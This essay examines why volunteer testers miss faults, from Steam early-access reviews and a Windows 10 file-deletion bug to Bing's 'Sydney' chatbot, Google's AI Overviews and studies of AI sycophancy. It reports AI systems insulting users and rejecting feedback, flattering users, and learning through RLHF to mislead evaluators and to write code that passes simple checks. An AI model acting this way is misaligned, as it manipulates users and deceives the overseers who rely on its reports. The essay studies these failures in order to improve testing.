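Steam, the dominant online shop for computer games, has sold unfinished games under the label "Early Access" since March 2013. Buyers know that the game may be incomplete or full of bugs, and they can give the developers feedback during development. *An empirical study of early access games on the Steam platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) examined all 1,182 such games identifiable on Steam in March 2016. Of these, 396 had since left early access, so the study could compare reviews of the same game from before and after it left.

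A Steam reviewer either recommends a game or doesn't. The median game had 88 percent positive reviews during early access and 69 percent afterwards. The rate of positive reviews was higher during early access than afterwards for 88 percent of games.

Lin and colleagues measured the size of the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every early-access rate with every later rate. It is the proportion of pairs in which the early rate is higher minus the proportion in which the later rate is higher. It is 0 if the two sets of rates overlap completely and 1 if every early rate is higher than every later one. The value here was 0.454, which means that, ignoring ties, the early rate was higher in about 73 percent of pairs. By the thresholds the researchers used, this is a medium effect, just below the 0.474 cutoff for a large one.

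Early buyers may be more tolerant than later ones. Someone who pays for an unfinished game presumably likes the idea of it very much, and less devoted customers buy later. This explanation best fits the hypothesis about volunteers, and it agrees with Li and Hitt's example of computer games.

But the same person might also judge a game differently before and after its release. A player who tolerates crashes in an unfinished game can reasonably be annoyed by them in the finished one. If lowered expectations explain the generous reviews, choosing testers at random would not fix the problem, because randomly chosen users would also be more lenient if they knew they had a preview.

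The games changed too. Double Fine Productions took its space-station game *Spacebase DF-9* out of early access in October 2014 without many of the features it had planned, after sales failed to cover the cost of development. Nearly four fifths of the game's reviews were negative, and many players felt betrayed. These players may have been just as tolerant as the people who had liked the game a year earlier. Later reviewers were also often judging a game at a different price. Of the 300 games in the comparison that had not been free throughout, 91 cost more after leaving early access and 64 cost less.

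Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not establish cause. They thought tolerant buyers were the more likely explanation, but suggested that developers who use early access may also be good at keeping players happy. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same players through a game's release, or give the unfinished version to people who had not asked for it and tell only some of them that it was unfinished.

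The reviews are a slightly unreliable record of what people thought at the time. According to *User Reviews*, Steam's current guide for developers, a review loses its early-access label if the player updates it after the full release. An early fan who turned against the finished game would count only as a later critic. Steam may also prompt players to revise a negative review if they keep playing after posting it. If similar rules applied in 2016, some opinions will have been counted in the wrong group, though it is hard to say which group gained.

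Reviewers also influence each other, whereas the formula for finding bugs assumes that they judge independently. In a study of Steam reviews, Di Lizia found that a 10 percent rise in a game's average rating increased the probability of a positive review by 5.4 percent before Steam changed a policy, and by 2.8 percent afterward. Early-access testers who share a forum may influence each other in the same way. If the first twenty posts praise the new model's warmth, the next tester might not mention his doubts.

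Lenient testers can still give developers plenty of feedback. Early-access players were slightly less likely to write a review, but they were more active on the games' discussion forums, where the median was 0.04 posts per owner during early access and 0.02 afterwards. Lin and colleagues described these posts as mostly concrete questions and suggestions. A player can love a game, recommend it, and still tell its developer what is wrong with it. Generous ratings therefore do little harm to a company looking for faults, as long as testers also report the faults they find.

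PC Gamer's *Steam study finds users leave negative reviews more quickly than positive ones* describes later research by Lin's team on almost 11 million reviews, in which players complained more about a game's design than about its bugs. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants testers to criticise a chatbot's manner. However, players who complain about a game's design have usually been bored or frustrated by it, and a user whom a chatbot flatters may not feel bored or frustrated.

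Data on early-access games suggest that a company can't expect stricter reviews merely by keeping a programme open for longer. Among the 227 games for which Lin and colleagues could determine the length of early access, the median was 225 days and the longest was 929. The correlation between length and the rate of positive reviews was −0.06, which is close to zero. New people kept buying these games throughout, so the correlation doesn't show whether individual players lost patience.

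### Reports of deleted files

On 2 October 2018, Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 that deleted some people's files. Several Windows Insiders, volunteers who run unfinished versions of Windows on their own computers, had reported the same problem months earlier.

The fault affected people who had changed where Windows kept their documents, pictures or other standard folders. Suppose that Marek, the baker, ran out of space on his C drive in 2017 and told Windows to use a documents folder on his new D drive instead. Windows asked whether to move his existing files, and he said no. His new recipes then went to D, while the old ones stayed in the original folder on C. When he installed the October update, it deleted the original folder and the recipes in it. For some people, an early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, had changed a folder's location without their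 knowledge when they turned on automatic saving.

Microsoft explained the origin of the fault in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018). After the previous update, in April, users who had moved their folders complained that Windows was showing them an extra, empty copy. Microsoft wrote code to remove the empty duplicates. Combined with another change to how Windows assembled the update, this code removed the original folders even when they were not empty. In responding to users' complaints about a small nuisance, Microsoft created a much worse problem through a combination of changes, much as OpenAI later did with HH.

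Reports of data loss came from one in 10,000 installations. A few months later, Liles and Mauceri (2019) wrote in *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* that hundreds of thousands of Insiders were running test versions. If 200,000 of them had installed the faulty code, and the fault struck them as often as the public, about 20 would have lost files. That is enough for Insiders to find the bug, as they did, but reports of it would have been very few compared with all the other feedback Insiders send.

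Journalists at first assumed that Microsoft had overlooked the reports among the many others it received. BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft* suggested that too few other testers had voted for them in the Feedback Hub, the app Insiders use to report problems, or that Microsoft could not reproduce the fault. Fortune (2018) relayed a report that nobody had flagged the issue because it seemed to affect only a few users.

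In November, Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* gave a different explanation, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Microsoft's engineers had seen the reports but thought they already knew the cause. For two years, a few Insiders every month had written that an update had deleted their files. Engineers had found that Windows was logging these people into a temporary account after the update. The documents folder there was empty, but their files were safe in their usual account. Microsoft added a pop-up message to explain this and considered the matter closed. When some Insiders later did lose their files, they described it in almost the same words.

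This account is more specific and more plausible than the earlier guesses, though it rests on anonymous sources who had some reason to prefer an honest mix-up to neglect. Both explanations could be true. Two hundred new reports in a week would probably have made somebody doubt that the old cause was responsible, whereas a handful looked like the usual number. The same update also had a second fault that could lead to data loss, and according to Softpedia's *Is Microsoft Ignoring Windows 10 Bug Reports*, testers had reported that one before the release too. A single confusion between two bugs would not explain why both faults were missed. Some years later, Microsoft also overlooked early complaints about its Bing chatbot.

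Microsoft stopped the release after two days. Until then, only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get it, so the members of the public who exposed the fault were also self-selected and fairly keen. The Insiders had already noticed the deleted files, but the public's complaints reached the press as well as Microsoft.

On 9 October, Microsoft added a field to the Feedback Hub where testers could rate how severe a problem was, on a scale of 1 to 10 according to Windows Central. Microsoft wanted to catch serious faults that few people report. In *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018), published the day the update returned in November, it described its difficulty with "high-impact issues where there is low volume and potentially weak signals". In the same article, Microsoft reported that the April version of Windows 10 had the best customer ratings of any so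 far. A fault that affects one installation in 10,000 would barely change such ratings.

The new field was a good idea, but if Windows Central's account is right, it would not have solved this problem. A tester who logs in, finds an empty documents folder and believes ten years of photographs are gone will choose 10, even if the photographs are safe in another account. Microsoft could have distinguished testers who had lost files from those who hadn't by asking a few of them to look in their other accounts.

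Microsoft later changed how it read reports. By April 2019 it was receiving about 20,000 pieces of feedback a day, and *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* (2019) describes using machine learning to group them and pick out rare but serious ones, particularly those about data loss. The company said this cut the time needed to detect such a problem from days to hours.

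Microsoft has also changed what its volunteers get to test. It used to switch on some new features gradually, so a tester could install a version of Windows and still not have the feature that Microsoft had just announced. In *Windows quality update* (2026), Microsoft promised to end this in the Beta channel, one of the two main versions of the programme. In the other, called Experimental, testers can now choose which new features to try. This adds a second round of self-selection, because the people who try a feature will be those who found it appealing.

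### From deleted files to flattery

If Marek's recipes vanish, he knows something is wrong, is upset, and has good reason to tell Microsoft. He may be mistaken about the cause, as the people in temporary accounts were, but he will recognise the loss as a problem. He might not see a problem with the chatbot's praise for his angry letter, because he could take it as a favour.

The formula for finding bugs shows how much this could matter. Let r be the probability that a tester who encounters a trait also recognises it, objects to it and reports it. The chance that a given trait goes unreported is then

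e^(−λrXτ)

where λ is now the rate at which a tester merely encounters it. With the earlier numbers (1,000 testers, 30 days and a 1 in 10,000 chance per day) and an r of 1, the trait has a 5 percent chance of going unreported. If only one in a hundred of the testers who encounter flattery would report it, the chance rises to 97 percent. The company would need 100,000 testers to get it back down to 5 percent. If all the volunteers enjoy the flattery, r is zero and no number of them will help.

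Constant agreement with users would have a much higher λ than an obscure bug, so this calculation is too pessimistic for something as blatant as HH. It may be about right for a model that flatters only in certain kinds of conversation.

By the same formula, a company can also make up for a shorter test by using more testers. A thousand people testing for 30 days and 30,000 people testing for one day both provide 30,000 days of testing, and they are equally likely to find a bug that occurs at random. The longer test is better for detecting an effect that takes weeks to build up.

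Automatic measurements helped Microsoft where user reports fell short, but similar measurements are difficult to design for flattery. Liles and Mauceri described more than 1,000 measures that the company tracked every day before a release. One was how often opening a new tab failed in its Edge browser. An attempt succeeded if the browser recorded three events in the right order within a set time, and the measure was off target if more than 0.15 percent of attempts failed. Engineers could write that rule because they knew exactly what a successful new tab was. A chatbot's flattering response would count as a success by any measure of that sort, because it arrives on time, the user often clicks thumbs-up, and the conversation continues.

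A confusion like the one over the temporary accounts, however, could easily happen with a chatbot. Testers of any new model will complain about its tone, and many of these complaints are matters of taste, such as too many exclamation marks or too few jokes. An engineer who has read fifty of them, and already has a setting that makes the model less chatty, might reasonably treat "It was too kind about my letter" as another. A severity score would help even less here than it did for Windows, because hardly anyone would rate excessive kindness as a severe problem.

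Microsoft could also find out what happened to a tester's files by looking for them on his computer. But a developer would need to hear from Marek's partner to know whether Marek's letter was fair.

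## Bing chat and Google's AI Overviews

Four years after the deleted files, Microsoft missed another early warning. A user in India complained about the chatbot in Bing, its search engine, more than two months before the company launched it widely. Google spent a year testing AI-written answers on volunteers before adding them to its ordinary search results, and those volunteers seem to have been satisfied. Within days of a wider release, both products embarrassed their makers when Bing insulted people and Google recommended putting glue on pizza. These faults should have been easier for testers to catch than flattery, because most people dislike being insulted and know that glue isn't edible.

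### The complaint from India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, according to a company statement in Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The people who used it were Bing users who may not have known they were testing anything, rather than an early-access cohort in the usual sense, so it is hard to blame self-selection for whatever went wrong in India.

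On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum reporting that the chatbot was misbehaving. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes the exchange Gupta posted, in which the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." It also rejected criticism. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes it as saying "I am perfect and superior" and "I am beyond your feedback."

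Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative answering questions on the forum, who presumably hadn't been told that Bing had a chatbot, asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, she seemed to have no idea what was going on.

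Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so an engineer who read the thread might have blamed the replies on provocation. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what Bing wrote to other people the following February, which a hoaxer in November could hardly have predicted.

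### The February preview

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 as a limited preview. Anyone could join the waiting list, and Microsoft planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. Most of the testers were volunteers, and some were journalists.

Besides using a forum, Microsoft prepared for the launch by red-teaming the underlying model from late summer 2022, running several rounds of red-teaming on Bing itself, and having people test it without trying to provoke it (*The new Bing*, 2023). It also simulated conversations. Microsoft's experts wrote templates for exchanges that might go wrong, an AI agent played the user, and GPT-4 labelled any harmful content in the results. The measures that Microsoft named covered harmful content, claims that Bing's sources did not support, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A chatbot could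 do quite well on all of these measures and still send users sulky messages or declarations of love.

Within about a week, users were posting hostile conversations with Bing. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes one in which Bing called a user "unreasonable and stubborn" for trying to correct it. Then Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published a conversation in which the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had seen very similar behavior in India three months earlier.

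The ratings showed little of this. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of testers' feedback on the AI-powered answers was a thumbs-up. (Bloomberg gave the figure as 77 percent.) It also acknowledged that Bing could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, but told testers that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

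Microsoft offered two explanations. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The system's design makes both plausible. For each response, Bing sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, some search results and a set of hidden instructions about how to behave. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 words long and each exchange adds 200 words. Leaving aside the search results, the instructions make up half of the text after five exchanges and a quarter after fifteen. If the user has argued with the model throughout those fifteen exchanges, the argument makes up the other three quarters.

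On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and limited users to 50 turns a day. It explained in another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, an employee who read 100 random conversations would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none that long. Many users wanted longer chats back, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day.

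The volunteers in the preview therefore did well, exposing the product's worst behaviour within days even though they had been keen enough to join a waiting list and mostly approved of it. A few held two-hour sessions with the search engine, which probably only enthusiasts would do.

### What reached Microsoft's decision-makers

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter on 19 February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

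He may have accurately reported what he had seen. If his team counted only feedback sent from within Bing, and nobody searched the support forum, they could have found no complaints even though one had been posted elsewhere on Microsoft's website. This is a guess, though the representative's puzzled reply fits it. Parakhin had also treated a lack of complaints as a sign that the chatbot was behaving well. That inference was risky for rudeness, which people tend to complain about, and would be much riskier for flattery.

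Other accounts suggest that warnings also circulated outside the forum. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, whose technology Bing used, had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave a second-hand account of the tests in India. He said that Microsoft did not get approval for the tests from the two companies' joint safety board, which was supposed to review new models before release. He also said that the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

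If Kokotajlo is right, some reports reached people whose job was to act on them. Gupta's complaint could still have been overlooked on the forum, as reports of missing files at Microsoft had been overlooked among similar ones, while other complaints got through and had no effect. Either way, at least one user had encountered the fault, recognised it, objected to it and reported it, but the last of the five conditions failed. The process failed at much the same point with the GPT-4o update, but there the warning came from OpenAI's own staff and the company knowingly overruled it.

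Microsoft said that the chatbot in India used "earlier models", which would make complaints about it weaker evidence about the model that replaced them. In 2024 a Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft confirmed in April 2026, after an investigation by The New Yorker, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

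The original statement may still be literally true, since Microsoft could have begun with earlier models in 2020 and switched to GPT-4 in 2022. It is also unclear which model insulted Gupta. But even without knowing that, Microsoft could have entered Gupta's messages into the new Bing before the launch and checked whether it responded the same way.

### A year in Search Labs

Google began its test more openly in May 2023, when its *Supercharging Search with generative AI* invited people in the United States to sign up for Search Labs, a programme of early experiments. The main experiment was the Search Generative Experience (SGE), which put an AI-written summary with links above the usual search results. On 25 May, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023) announced that Google was starting to let in people from the waiting list.

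When Google extended the programme to India and Japan that August, Budaraju (2023) wrote in *Bringing generative AI in Search to more people around the world* that people were having a positive experience and asking "entirely new types of questions". Satisfaction was highest among those aged 18 to 24. Google did not publish the scores, or say how many testers had complained or what their complaints were.

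Google also seems to have worried that its volunteers were unusual. Schwartz's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* reported that in March 2024 the company began showing the summaries to a small share of American users who had not opted in, to learn what a "more general population" thought of them. Tom's Guide's *Google is testing generative AI in its main search results* gave the reason that people who opt into experimental features tend to be power users.

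This was a sensible correction for self-selection, which few companies seem to make. But Google also chose which searches would produce a summary, starting with questions where it thought AI would be especially helpful and was confident of the quality, such as how to get marks off painted walls. The March test therefore had more typical users than Search Labs did, but probably easier questions.

Google released the feature to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024 under the name AI Overviews. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, announced the release in *Generative AI in Search* (2024). She wrote that people had already used the feature billions of times in Search Labs, and that they used Search more as a result and were "more satisfied with their results". She also wrote that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week.

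By 24 May, screenshots of absurd answers from Google's AI Overviews had spread widely. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, attributed the answers to the gullibility of language models, which had repeated articles from the satirical newspaper The Onion and jokes from Reddit. One overview used satire to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Another repeated a suggestion that glue would help cheese stick to pizza.

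### Google's explanation

Reid published an explanation, Google's *AI Overviews*, on 30 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) covered it the next day. She wrote that the company had tested the feature with red-teamers, samples of typical queries and a proportion of live search traffic, but conceded that none of this could match millions of people trying it with "many novel searches".

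Her main example was the question of how many rocks to eat. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google this, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. Google calls such a gap a data void. Satire from The Onion had filled this one, and a company that makes geological software had republished it on its website. Google had designed the overviews to show only information that top web results supported. The top result for this question was the satire, so the overview accurately repeated what it said.

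Reid attributed other bad answers to sarcastic forum posts and to misread language on web pages. She also said that some people seemed to be typing nonsense to produce errors, and that many of the most alarming screenshots were fake. Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on advice from forums.

Her account is convincing about the rocks but less so about the glue, because people do wonder why the cheese slides off their pizza, and a volunteer could easily have asked. Seven months before the release, Venkatachary (2023) wrote in *An overview of SGE* that SGE aimed not to produce a summary where there was a data void, and that evaluations had already found it misreading sources. Google therefore knew about both weaknesses and believed, or at least hoped, that its safeguards would deal with them.

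It is also unlikely that Google had switched the feature off for odd questions during the test, since 9to5Google (2024) observed shortly after the release that AI answers seemed less common than they had been in the experiment. A tester who asked about eating rocks would probably have got some kind of summary, but it might have been a different one. In October 2023 SGE ran on the models MUM and PaLM 2, whereas the released version used a new Gemini model. Like Microsoft's users in India, the volunteers had spent at least part of the test on a different model from the one that failed.

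A rough calculation shows how far the rarity of these questions can explain the testers' silence. Suppose that one search in ten billion asks how many rocks to eat, and that volunteers saw two billion summaries in a year. The chance that any of them asked is about 18 percent. But the web has plenty of other jokes that a model could take seriously. If 1,000 equally rare questions lead to such jokes, volunteers would have asked them about 200 times, or once in every ten million searches. So some volunteers probably did see an absurd answer. Even if they had complained every time, they would have sent only about four complaints a week, among feedback from people who were mostly pleased.

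If 300 million people saw one overview a day after the release, they would have matched the volunteers' two billion in a week. By chance alone, they would have seen about as many absurd answers in that week as the volunteers had in a year. Unlike the volunteers, the public then went looking for more. One funny screenshot prompted thousands of people to type in silly questions of their own, which raised the rate of absurd answers far above one in ten million. A volunteer who saw the same answer in an experiment had less reason to be surprised by it and fewer people to share it with.

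In the bug-finding formula, λ (the rate at which a tester encounters a given fault) was close to zero for these questions. Google's volunteers therefore mostly failed the first of the five conditions, while Microsoft's user in India met four of them. Better handling of reports might have prevented Microsoft's failure, but it would have helped Google much less, because Google needed its testers to ask stranger questions.

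Google's averages barely reflected the episode, and they could all be accurate even though the product had just been ridiculed nationwide. Reid repeated on 30 May that people were more satisfied with their search results, and said the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts Google already displayed above its links. She added that overviews had violated Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million different queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it would not include answers that were merely wrong.

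### Long conversations and unusual uses

Bing's hostility usually took a long conversation to appear, and flattery may too. Microsoft explained the hostility by saying that the model reflects the user's tone, and that explanation applies just as well to friendliness. Someone who confides in such a model for an hour could get increasing warmth and agreement, and would be much less likely to post the result on a support forum than someone who argued with it and got hostility back.

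Keen volunteers are useful testers because they produce many more long conversations than a random sample of users, most of whom would leave a search chatbot within five turns. But people who talk to a chatbot for two hours because they enjoy it may not object to whatever is keeping them there. When Microsoft limited the length of conversations, many testers asked for longer ones again. Some of them only wanted to search more effectively, so it would be unfair to treat the request as a sign of attachment.

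A limit on conversation length can also hide a fault from the next group of testers. In the audit of GPT-4o, the escalation came at around the seventh turn, so volunteers limited to five or six turns would have missed it. The limit would also have protected them, but a developer that planned to lift it later would not have learned how the model behaved in longer conversations.

People used both companies' products in ways the companies had not planned for. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with Bing for "social entertainment", and Google had tested samples of typical queries. Recruiting more testers of the same kind is an inefficient way to find such uses, because most of them will also ask typical questions. A developer could instead ask some testers to spend an evening arguing with the model, or to consult it about a family quarrel. This would have been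 an easy way to find Bing's hostile replies. It would work less well for flattery, because a tester who has invented the quarrel has no real feelings about it for the model to soothe.

Venkatachary also reported that human evaluators were more likely to trust fluid, conversational responses and less likely to catch errors in them. Letting the models write this way also made errors more likely. Google therefore kept SGE's style rather stiff and trained it not to write in the first person. Marek, who bakes for a living, would have caught the glue in any style, but he would have a harder time spotting bad advice about his business partner in a warm, well-written paragraph.

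## Experiments on whether people notice flattery and prefer it

Google's evaluators overlooked errors in fluent writing, whereas the people who came back to HH every day may have noticed its flattery and enjoyed it. A company could help testers who overlook flattery by telling them what to look for, but that would do little for testers who like it. Most experiments on sycophancy measure whether people like it. Fewer test whether they notice it, and the two kinds of result are easy to confuse.

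### Raters and convincing mistakes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with pairs of responses that raters had already compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, or came closer to the user's own beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices:

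P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters gave that feature. The function σ converts the total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50 percent.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response a rater chose, though raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an agreeable response would win at most about 56 of 100 comparisons with an otherwise identical one. That effect is too small to notice in one rater's choices, but a model trained on thousands of choices can still learn it.

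Some of this preference was probably reasonable, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how much each response in 18,060 comparisons from the same collection agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

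Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can tell a convincing falsehood from a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote one paragraph correcting the user and another agreeing as persuasively as it could. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

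Two figures from this work describe the choices of a preference model, not of people. Developers train such a model, partly on human judgments, to predict which response raters will like. The model chose the flattering response over a bare "I don't think that's right" 95 percent of the time, and over a full explanation 45 percent of the time when the misconception was among the hardest.

The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable paragraph did not flatter them. A tester who already believes the misconception would have an extra reason to accept the paragraph.

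Sharma and colleagues suggested combining the judgments of more people. This helps only when each person is right more often than wrong. If five raters judge independently and each picks the truthful response 60 percent of the time, a majority of them will pick it 68 percent of the time. If a more persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority will be right only 32 percent of the time, and adding raters will lower that further.

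Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on approval can cause such a decline. They hired 35 freelancers on Upwork, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Each question had two possible answers, and evaluators had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged programs instead. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more when they were right, and neither knew which responses came from before RLHF and which from after.

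| Task and what the training rewarded | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | Evaluators' errors after RLHF | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarding what earlier evaluators had accepted | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, rewarding what voters on the public website Chatbot Arena preferred | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, rewarding those that passed the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

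The models hardly became more accurate. They learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple checks but were harder to read. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5 percent, higher than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The evaluators were under severe time pressure. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), and most people can read only about 750 words in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the evaluators' accuracy was close to chance. A tester with two weeks and the relevant documents would do better. But extra time helps less when Marek asks whether his letter was fair, because he has no passage to check the response against.

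No one was flattering these evaluators either, so the experiment concerns persuasion more than sycophancy. It matters for early access because testers receive a model after this sort of training, when it may already have learned to persuade people who judge as they do. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o rewarded approval in much the same way.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues studied advice about people's own conduct, where flattery is harder to check. Before running experiments on people, they measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In all of the chosen Reddit posts, the forum's verdict had gone against the poster. The measure was

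endorsement rate = affirming responses ÷ (affirming + non-affirming responses)

Cheng and colleagues reported that the models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. People affirmed users in 39 percent of the requests for advice and, by design, in none of the Reddit posts. The models' rates were 48 and 51 percentage points higher. For the harmful acts, which had no human comparison, the models' rate was 47 percent.

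The formula excludes responses that took no clear side. For a typical model, this left only 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so these two rates describe a minority of the models' responses. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also counted the ambiguous responses in various ways, and the models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did.

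The choice of human baseline is harder to defend. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised the issue of calibration in a letter to *Science*. Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, quotes part of the letter. The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and they expect a different amount of agreement in each role. This objection weakens the claim that models agree too much, but it does not affect the experiments on how people react to excessive agreement.

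Three experiments included a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single response that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One of the two also varied whether the response was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

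In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, varying style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
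|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants rated the sycophantic model's responses 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. They also trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

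In every experiment, sycophancy changed people's opinion of their own conduct more than their opinion of the response. A feedback form that asks testers to rate a model would therefore measure the smaller effect. To measure the larger one, a developer would have to ask testers about their own conduct in quarrels and compare their answers with those of people who used a different model.

People who believed that an AI had written the response trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. Warm wording made no significant difference to that judgment either.

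The comparison in these experiments was between approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral responses as approval. The 9 percent is thus the difference between hearing that you were right and hearing that you were wrong, and it is perhaps surprising that it wasn't larger. It does not show how people would choose between a flattering adviser and a tactful one who helped them see both sides. Each participant also saw only one version, whereas an early-access tester can usually compare the new model with the old one. (In one month-long trial, people chose among three styles of AI after trying each.)

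### What participants noticed

It is less clear whether the participants recognised the flattery. Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reported that participants found both versions objective at the same rate, and inferred from this that participants could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

The evidence that people fail to notice flattery is thin. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues wrote down their impressions after each conversation or response, and the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether they had called the AI objective, unbiased or neutral. In the sycophantic condition 7 percent did so, compared with 8 percent in the other, and the difference was not significant. More than nine in ten participants did not mention objectivity, and some of them may have noticed that the AI was just agreeing with them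 but written about something else. The researchers described the analysis as limited and exploratory, and it cannot show that people failed to notice.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers asked people how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. This fits the idea that recognising flattery offers some protection, but people who already felt they were right may also have been more willing to call an adviser objective for agreeing with them.

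Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said in Stanford's account that users know models flatter them but do not know that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Marek could notice that a chatbot is always nice about his letters without realising that he has become less willing to ring his partner and apologise. If he reported the niceness, he would probably call it a harmless quirk of style.

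Political conversations give clearer evidence about perceived bias. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged their views, and saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots also made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain.

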